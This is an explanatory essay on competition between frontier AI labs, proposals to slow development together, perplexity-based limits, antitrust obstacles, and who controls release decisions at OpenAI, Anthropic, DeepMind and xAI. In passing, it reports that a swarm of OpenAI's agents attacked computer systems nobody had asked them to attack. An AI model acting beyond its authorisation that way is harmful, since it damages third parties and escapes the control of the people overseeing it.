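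Armstrong and colleagues suggest refinements such as fuzzy information and different levels of enmity for different teams. Another useful change is to let the trailing team wrongly believe that the leader's safety level is only $b$, when it is actually $s$. The trailing team will then stay behind as long as $s \le \Delta + b(1 - e)$. With an advantage of 0.2 and $e = 0.5$, the leader can set its safety level as high as 0.4 and stay ahead if its rival trusts it, but only 0.3 if the rival believes the level is 0.2. Distrust therefore makes the leader less safe even when it is mistaken, so a careful lab has reason to want outsiders to check its claims.

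### A lead in months

For a real lab, $\Delta$ corresponds to its lead over its nearest rival, measured in time. Suppose the lead is three months, which is also the longest delay that Hobbhahn's imaginary lab would accept. If the rival keeps up its pace, the leader can spend up to three months on safety work that doesn't improve its models and still be first.

Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) If these delays came one after the other, they would take up at least eight of the thirteen weeks.

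A lab's lead gives it a limited total amount of time for safety work that its rival skips. If that work adds a month to each generation of models, a three-month lead is gone after three generations. The main attraction of slowing down together is that the lead doesn't shrink if the rival does the same extra work.

A head start also gives a lab less time when the whole field speeds up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's published figures on how well its models predict text after pretraining. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the new rate, a lab could close in about seven weeks a gap that used to take a year. These figures come from one company and a small test set, and the philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the acceleration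 is a measurement artifact. But if the acceleration is real, a lab with the same technical lead has much less time to read its test results and argue about them.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Labs have written this limit on caution into their own policies. OpenAI may adjust its requirements in response to a rival's high-risk release, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. This last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful lab, but OpenAI can still lower its requirements in response to that lab's releases.

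The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development of its models if it failed to control their risks. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and everyone would be less safe. Its current policy promises a delay only while it believes it has a significant lead. The promise is therefore weakest when two labs are level, which is when the race model predicts the most danger.

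Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a leader that binds itself in advance, but their payoffs can be used to test Anthropic's argument. Suppose there are again two teams, the leader has an advantage of 0.2, $e = 0.5$, and the leader commits to total safety whatever its rival does. The rival overtakes it with a safety level just below 0.8 and has no reason to go lower. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 20%, so here the commitment makes everyone safer, even though the leader loses.

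Adding a third team, level with the second, reverses the result. Once the leader is out of contention, the other two keep cutting precautions to get ahead of each other until neither takes any, and disaster is certain.

So Anthropic's argument holds if the labs behind it are close to one another. It could also hold if those labs are less careful by temperament, a difference the model leaves out because every team in it has the same motives. Both conditions are plausible. But any lab that considers itself the most responsible can make the same argument, and several labs can believe that of themselves at once. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, described his former colleagues as "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly.

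A conditional promise that a lab means to keep can also be more honest than an unconditional one that it would abandon under pressure, because a pledge like that misleads the public and the lab's own staff. But outsiders can't easily check a condition such as "a significant lead", and the lab has a commercial interest in how it judges whether the condition is met.

Competition can also shorten testing without any change in policy. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months in. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That may be true of standard questions, since a computer can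 run thousands of them overnight, but it is less convincing for dangers that people find by experimenting with a model for weeks, like the ones in GPT-4. The report relied on anonymous testers at one company, so it isn't good evidence of how common the practice is.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can also make labs safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls this a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is compatible with success, and market forces then push other companies to copy it.

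His main example is recruiting. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

The race model can include this effect. Suppose a lab regains half the speed it loses to safety because its reputation attracts better researchers. The trailing team then has to cut its safety twice as far to overtake, and the safety level the leader can maintain without being overtaken doubles from $\Delta/e$ to $2\Delta/e$. With an advantage of $\Delta = 0.2$ and $e = 0.5$, that level rises from 0.4 to 0.8. If Amodei is right about the size of the effect, it matters a great deal.

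The evidence that competition spreads safety practices is mixed. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy, and that the others followed within months. The practice did spread, but SaferAI gave the frameworks low ratings. It is easier for companies to copy a document than a promise to stop training, and Anthropic has since withdrawn its own promise.

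Amodei doesn't say which practices his recruits mentioned or what the other companies then did. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the tactic, but points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters to recruits.

Amodei admits a bigger problem, which is that the strategy works better for the leading company, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly, but that its record supports the strategy overall. He says it gave up revenue or a substantial part of its lead many times. For example, he said at the Council on Foreign Relations that shortly before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic held back an early model because it didn't want to start a race. He believes this decision had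 real commercial consequences.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is running both a race to superintelligence and a race to the top, and is drawing its rivals into both. He considers Anthropic's version of the top "woefully inadequate", so he thinks this is a bad trade. He adds that Anthropic could pull others upward from second place or joint first. Amodei agrees that this would work to some extent, but less powerfully.

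A recent exchange supports Mowshowitz on this point. On 22 November OpenAI published the pretraining figures that Cotra and colleagues analysed, and on 4 December Anthropic published its own. Anthropic followed OpenAI in this case, whereas Amodei describes the leader as setting the example.

Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and led an internal research infrastructure team there before leaving in 2026, makes a more psychological criticism in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). Zarkesh accepts that the company's founders were sincere and that Amodei cares deeply about the world, but argues that this belief makes compromises on safety easier to justify. If Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, there is an altruistic reason to keep it ahead.

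Zarkesh traces the effect of competition through Anthropic's changing strategy. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It later aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh includes the pledge to pause among the safety policies that Anthropic gave up because of competition.

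This also gives the company an incentive to think badly of its rivals. The more charitably Anthropic views OpenAI, the harder it is to defend its own speed as a safety measure. In the race model, such distrust makes everyone less safe. Zarkesh believes it has already hampered cooperation between labs and between countries.

Zarkesh was well placed to see the company's culture, but the letter doesn't document how its leaders reached any particular decision. The letter also credits Anthropic with "meaningful unilateral sacrifices", including delaying its next training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work. These are evidence against the strongest version of the criticism, that Anthropic will never risk its position. But Anthropic made them while it was ahead, so they don't show what it would do if it fell behind.

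The race to the top probably works for practices that require little sacrifice or that impress recruits and customers. It is less likely to get labs to halt a model when a rival is close behind, because a lab that does so may lose the position that made others want to copy it.

### Calls to slow down together

If neither altruism nor reputation is enough, the remaining option is to change the race by agreement. In the two-team example with $e = 0.5$, agreeing to total safety instead of racing raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the trailing team's from 0.2 to 0.5.

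But the trailing team could sign the agreement and then secretly lower its safety to just below 0.8, which would let it win with an expected payoff of almost 0.8. The agreement therefore needs a way to catch cheating, which is why Amodei's proposals begin with evaluators working inside each lab. With $e = 1$, the agreement has a worse problem, because the trailing team gets nothing whether it races or signs and so has no reason to sign.

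Labs began to call publicly for such an agreement in the second half of 2026. At the end of July, more than 1,000 people in the technology industry, including Amodei, asked the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. In September, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): placing evaluators inside every frontier lab; setting common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries; and then coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He wants to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, but still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

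In 2023, Amodei thought slowing down made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if labs used it for alignment.

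Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea within days. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he expected the shift towards safety to have downsides but thought it would be worth it. In its earlier post on AI progress, OpenAI had suggested that frontier labs should agree on shared safety principles, and had asked whether the whole field should slow down as it approached self-improving AI.

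On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a statement posted with it, Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and human capabilities grow. The essay also calls building smarter AI imperative and defends competition as driving progress, giving people choice and helping prevent a concentration of power.

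That defence conflicts with the advice of Armstrong and colleagues, who suggest encouraging teams to merge. Their model doesn't include the danger of one company controlling the most powerful AI. Anyone who worries about that danger has a reason to keep several labs in the race and restrain all of them, even though fewer labs would be easier to restrain.

Landymore compares Altman's fears to a satirical headline because Altman runs one of the companies that could address them. Altman has a partial defence, since a lab that slows down alone may only change who comes first. But Anthropic had announced delays a few hours before his essay appeared, so a lab evidently doesn't have to wait for the others.

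Some critics ask whether the companies themselves should design the measures to slow AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. He also points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. The model gives some support to his suspicion, since in the example the leader gains 0.6 from the agreement and the trailing team gains 0.3. However, Altman and Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, whose companies are trailing, also responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. This could mean that they don't regard a rival's success as a disaster, or only that supporting an idea in public commits them to little.

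An agreement among American labs would also leave out developers elsewhere, mainly in China. Amodei had earlier argued that authoritarian countries would keep going if democratic ones slowed down. He now thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, provided that it keeps its controls on chip exports. Under an agreement, the time available for caution depends on the labs' lead over outside developers instead of their leads over each other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first lab is three months ahead of the second and nine months ahead of the best developer outside the agreement. It can spend three months on caution if it acts alone, or nine months with the agreement.

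### What the limit would measure

To slow down together, labs need to agree on what to slow. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls for log-perplexity (the pretraining loss that models are trained to minimize) to become a shared measure of progress.

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then its log-perplexity over $N$ tokens is

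$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i.$$

A lower number means better prediction. At 0.69, the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at values between about 0.68 and 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. They would then set another limit. The proposal is more specific than the pacing proposals that the Future of Life Institute criticized for having no triggers, because it includes both a numerical limit and a milestone that developers must reach before crossing it.

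Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the measure and quotes a METR employee on one of its advantages. Perplexity captures gains from using computing power more efficiently, if they improve pretraining, while a limit on computing power would miss them. Those gains seem to be a large part of AI's recent acceleration.

Perplexity doesn't capture what happens after pretraining. Labs then use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A perplexity limit set just below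 GPT-4's level would have stopped very little of the progress in that period.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic worries that labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. It also worries that labs would use the waiting time to find better training methods and could then leap ahead as soon as the limit rose.

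The numbers are also hard to compare between labs. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage, each accumulating 700 units of surprise over it. A model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens averages 0.70 units per token, while one that splits it into 1,300 averages 0.54. With a simple limit on surprise per token, Anthropic would have to stop first even if its models were no better.

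Labs could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead. Agreeing on the test text would be harder. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, and if it gave that code to its rivals, they could train on it.

Labs might also cheat to get around a limit on pre-training perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a lab could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict every Z in the test text poorly, so it would look less capable than it was. They still think a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other pacing proposals, and would accept it as part of a larger scheme.

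These objections seem strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only limit, but it could still be combined with a test of the finished model. Pachocki's proposal already allows for other measurements.

Rivalry makes it hard to judge the objections on their merits. Zarkesh expects every measure to favour some labs over others, and thinks OpenAI may believe that this one favours OpenAI. Before Kaplan replied, Zarkesh also predicted that almost any mechanism would face reasonable arguments against it, and that Anthropic might struggle to separate those arguments from its competitive interests. Kaplan's objections fit this prediction because they are reasonable, but they would be just as reasonable coming from someone with no stake in Anthropic. Kaplan's decision to publish the loss curve is better evidence of good faith, because labs guard this information closely. Pachocki acknowledged that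 publishing OpenAI's figures showed its competitors more clearly where it stood.

### The antitrust obstacle

American competition law makes an agreement even harder. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal to limit output is a standard example. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not to train a better model before some date, they would be limiting the quality of their products.

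Antitrust law may prohibit labs from coordinating even when their motive is good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law doesn't allow competitors to justify an agreement by claiming that competition is harmful. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

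The companies have asked for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call this request "a ruse". Suspicion is reasonable, since companies allowed to discuss when to train their next models could easily go on to discuss when to release them and what to charge. But if a lab has no legal protection, its lawyers may advise it to avoid the talks that would let it slow down without falling behind its competitors.

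Congress could avoid much of this problem by setting the limit itself, because companies that obey a law don't need an agreement with each other. A narrower solution would exempt only agreements on a published training limit, with officials present at the talks, and leave prices, customers and release dates under the ordinary rules.

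## Owners, boards and investors

Whether a lab slows down alone or by agreement, someone inside it has to accept a loss of revenue, and someone else may be able to overturn that decision. Suppose a lab concludes that a finished model is too dangerous to sell, and that holding it back for a year would cost, say, $20 billion. A willing chief executive can order the delay, but a delay is harder to secure if the chief executive refuses, or if the owners would rather replace the chief executive than lose the money.

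### Who can dismiss a chief executive, and who can sue

Anthropic, OpenAI's commercial company and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, are all Delaware corporations. Normally the shareholders of such a company elect a board of directors, and the board hires, supervises and dismisses the chief executive. Shareholders can't directly order the company to sell or withhold a product, but they can elect new directors, who can reverse a decision to sell or withhold it or dismiss whoever made that decision.

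Shareholders can also sue directors for neglecting their duties. Delaware courts rarely second-guess directors who decide in good faith, with good information and without a personal stake. But directors of an ordinary corporation should be able to explain how a decision serves shareholders in the long run. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the founders of Craigslist defended an anti-takeover measure as protecting the site's public-service culture, and the court struck the measure down. A board that withheld the $20 billion model could argue that it was avoiding lawsuits and a ruined reputation. That argument would usually be enough, but it is weaker if the people harmed could never trace the harm to the company.

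A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, states that its directors have to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

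The Delaware statute makes this duty easy to satisfy. The directors' decision has to be informed and disinterested, and it can't be one that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Directors may therefore give up the $20 billion with little fear of a lawsuit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, describes the status as protection from angry investors in this situation. But directors may also release the model, as long as they honestly weighed the danger first.

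Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and in a listed company they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic's shares cost $83 in its offering, so the threshold at that price is about 24,100 shares. A rich safety campaigner could afford this, but would then have to prove that no sensible person would have approved the release.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law allows directors of a public benefit corporation to consider the public but doesn't make them answerable to it. Anthropic did not think this was enough, so it changed who elects its directors. OpenAI had tried something similar years earlier.

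### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business. Investors could earn profits up to a cap but couldn't elect directors. Microsoft, the largest investor, had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat. On paper, the directors could have ordered the company to give up any sum, and no investor could have stopped them.

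On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Four days later, without a court ruling or shareholder vote, he was on his way back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

OpenAI's staff were mainly responsible for reversing Altman's dismissal. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft made the threat credible by offering all of them jobs. It also had rights to use OpenAI's technology, so they could have resumed much the same work there. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the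 dismissal put that sale in doubt.

Other investors pressed for Altman's return, and some looked into suing. Their legal case was weak because OpenAI had warned them in writing to think of their investment as something like a donation. But once the staff were ready to leave, the investors didn't need a lawsuit to get Altman back.

According to the employees' letter, the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. That could make sense for a nonprofit worried about dangerous AI, but it would have achieved little here, because the researchers would have continued their work at Microsoft with no nonprofit overseeing them. The board had the right to dismiss the chief executive, but it had no way to keep the staff, and the lab would have been worth little without them.

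The episode is weaker evidence about how staff would respond to a decision made for safety. An independent review that OpenAI later commissioned found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety. The directors also never gave the staff a specific reason. A board that could show its employees a failed safety test might keep more of their support, although it would still be asking them to give up money.

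### OpenAI's restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on profits. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could influence the change because they supervise charities' assets. Both set conditions before agreeing not to object.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake in the commercial company, but it can appoint and remove all of the company's directors regardless of the size of that stake. Its Safety and Security Committee can also demand changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker finds both powers in OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general. On safety and security, the conditions require the commercial company's directors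 to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. Public benefit law is less strict and would let them weigh the $20 billion against the danger.

The committee could therefore order OpenAI to forgo the money, and outside shareholders could not vote to reverse the order. The foundation's board presumably could reverse it by replacing the committee's members. The staff could threaten to leave, as they did in 2023. But the attorneys general can now take OpenAI to court on the public's behalf if it breaks its commitments. Anthropic's structure has no equivalent public enforcer.

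The weak point is that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies nonprofits, considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals, but told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has made two exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings but has no vote there. These two directors can raise an alarm, but to win a vote on the foundation's board they would need support from colleagues who sit on both boards.

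That pressure will probably grow, because OpenAI is preparing its own share offering. Nolan reports that the offering could value the company at more than $1 trillion, though the date has slipped towards 2027.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its trust in 2023. The trust doesn't own the company in the usual sense and has no claim on its profits. Its power comes from a special kind of share, Class T, which lets it elect some of the directors. Anthropic now has five classes of common stock, and only Class A is for sale to the public.

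| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them | Yes |
| E | Employees, excluding the founders | A few specified matters | No |
| F | The seven founders, through a jointly owned company | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
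| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |

The trust's power to elect Anthropic's directors grew in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the lawyers who drafted the trust, describes a plan for it to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. The board later expanded to seven seats, and the trust has had the right to fill four of them since February 2026.

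The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the listing. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying a committee of the company's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. They hold no equity in Anthropic, as Anthropic (2026) noted when the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke joined them. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

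Anthropic's trustees can't order the company to withhold a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the prospectus, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. If Amodei refused to give up the $20 billion, the trustees would have to persuade or replace the four directors they elect. Those four would then have to outvote the other three to overrule Amodei or dismiss him.

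The trust's four directors can outvote the other three only if all four vote together. If the other three were opposed, and each of the trust's four had an independent 80% chance (an invented figure) of voting to hold the model back, the chance that all four would do so is $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$. The trust can improve these odds by replacing a director who disagrees, but that takes time, and it may need help to do so for one of its seats.

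That seat belongs to what the charter calls a "designated" director. When the trust nominates this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations but exempts Anthropic because the trust controls the board. In a serious dispute, the trust might therefore be sure of only three seats, and employees would have a say over the fourth. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign before they could influence who ran the company, whereas Anthropic's staff also have a formal vote.

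For much of 2026 the trust didn't have a majority in practice. It appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, in April, but another of its directors resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found the seat still vacant in October, which left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so Amodei would have decided if the board had split evenly on whether to hold back a model.

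### Who can change the trust

When Anthropic first described its Long-Term Benefit Trust, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It called this a failsafe for an experimental structure. AI Lab Watch objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the details were unclear and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked.

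Readers of Anthropic's charter have found that it protects the company's trust better than this suggests. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier version, concluded that the company couldn't disempower the trust as long as the Class T shares existed, and that only the trust could decide to convert them. In the September 2026 version, loops also found no override and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A separate voting agreement that might restrict how the trust chooses directors was not public either. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, complained from an investor's point of view that the trust can block important decisions under undisclosed terms.

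According to loops, the charter requires Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. The trustees could then ask the directors they appointed to intervene. This helps against a sudden sale of the company, but is less useful if those directors gradually become unwilling to act.

### What the listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and public investors now own a large part of the company. But the prospectus says buyers of Class A shares generally won't be able to affect the result of any vote, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders' single Class F share decides general votes, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose, and issuing more stock can't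 dilute it. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) traces this share design to the data company Palantir.

The founders vote the share as a group. If most of them can't agree, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which would leave the decision to the Class A shareholders. The founders might well split over something as serious as abandoning a product for safety. The trust would keep its four seats, but the Class A shareholders could then elect the other three directors.

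The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Board members will then serve staggered three-year terms, which will slow any outsider trying to take control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company until the share disappears and the trust to run it afterwards. He also reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. If he is right, the company's leaders and staff are now better placed than its investors to undo a safety decision. They may care more about safety than the average shareholder, but they also have more of their wealth in Anthropic.

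Once a company lists publicly, people who bought its shares can also seek damages under federal securities law if the prospectus or later statements misled them. Public benefit status is no defence. This gives Anthropic a reason to be frank about what it might sacrifice. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," but Mowshowitz thinks it plays down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. By his reading, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get AI to improve AI, and that a general slowdown has to cover the whole industry.

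Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its public listing and a private sale to suppliers, so forgoing $20 billion would use up about a sixth of it. That money makes a delay much easier to survive. But the company also has roughly $900 billion in commitments over the coming years, nearly all for computing, and about $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Some suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Google and Amazon can't vote on the directors, but a company with commitments this large can't go without new revenue for long. For a trustee who wanted a two-year halt, the computing bills would be a more immediate obstacle than shareholders.

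The structure faced an early test eleven days after the listing, when chief executive Dario Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run. He promised to extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. One day's trading can't isolate the announcement's effect, but investors evidently didn't panic. The test was an easy one, though, because Amodei wanted the delay and nobody had to overrule him.

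### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes. DeepMind has no separate owners who could protect or overrule it. It spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google rejected the idea in 2021. Alphabet's chief executive or board could order the division to give up $20 billion, but Page and Brin could elect directors who would reverse the order. Alphabet could afford the loss because its advertising business doesn't depend on selling the latest model, but no outside body is responsible for asking it to accept one.

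At xAI, the answer to both questions is Elon Musk. The company has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, and he is SpaceX's chief executive and controls most of its votes. He could stop a model one day and restart it the next. xAI began as a public benefit corporation in 2023 but had dropped that status by May 2024 without announcing it. A controlling owner can remove a company's public purpose as easily as adopt it, unless someone else has to consent. Anthropic's trust and attorneys general's oversight of OpenAI are attempts to provide that outside check.

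### Whether an unused power still matters

Critics can point to OpenAI's 2023 board crisis and argue that charters letting directors put safety ahead of profit fail when they matter most. Directors who forgo a large sum hurt the staff and investors whose cooperation they need, and those people can leave, withhold money or put pressure on the directors. On this view, a charter settles only small disputes, and staff and investors prevail in large ones.

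Defenders of the structure can reply that it may shape decisions even if nobody invokes it. Amodei knows which directors could dismiss him and may avoid proposals they would reject. Some investors who want the highest possible profit will put their money elsewhere because they know they can't take control. The law also doesn't oblige Anthropic's directors to sell a dangerous model, and that holds whether or not anyone has the courage to use the structure's powers.

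Anthropic's record partly fits the reply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes an exchange from October 2026, when Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI safety, criticized the company and Amodei responded. Amodei cited costly choices from the past year: strict filtering of biological questions, a delay to Anthropic's Mythos model, a clash with the US Department of War, a refusal to sell to companies based in China and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Calvin's list included $500 billion in computing deals and the decision to abandon unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's choices were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

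Neither list settles whether the trust made a difference. Founders who care about safety would make some of these sacrifices without a trust, and founders under pressure from rivals might make the same retreats with one. A decision on which the founders and trustees disagreed would help show the trust's effect, but no such disagreement has become public. The nearest candidate is the removal, in February 2026, of the pledge to halt development. Anthropic's policy at the time required the board to consult the trust about such changes, so the trustees had an opportunity to object. Outsiders can't tell whether they thought the new policy was better or objected and lost. Anthropic would lose little by publishing the trustees' advice on changes of this kind.

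The trust's choice of directors suggests how it sees its job. In October they were Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Experienced executives may be better than researchers at standing up to a chief executive, and two of the three sit on the board's safety and risk committee. But the trust can influence management quietly only if management believes it could win a vote, and it left one of its four seats empty for at least five months while Anthropic prepared to sell its shares.

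## Who decides whether a model is released

Employees test a model, a committee or an officer gives an opinion, and an executive approves the launch. Directors can overturn a release, but they seldom make the initial decision. GPT-6 Astra is a useful example because OpenAI published a long account of its tests shortly before releasing it in September 2026.

### From a test result to a launch at OpenAI

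Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a powerful new model goes through these steps:

1. Staff test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses dangerous requests, and write up the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments, decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or needs more tests.
3. If it has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, how well they work, and the remaining risk.
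4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes better ones.
5. The chief executive, or somebody the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.
6. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

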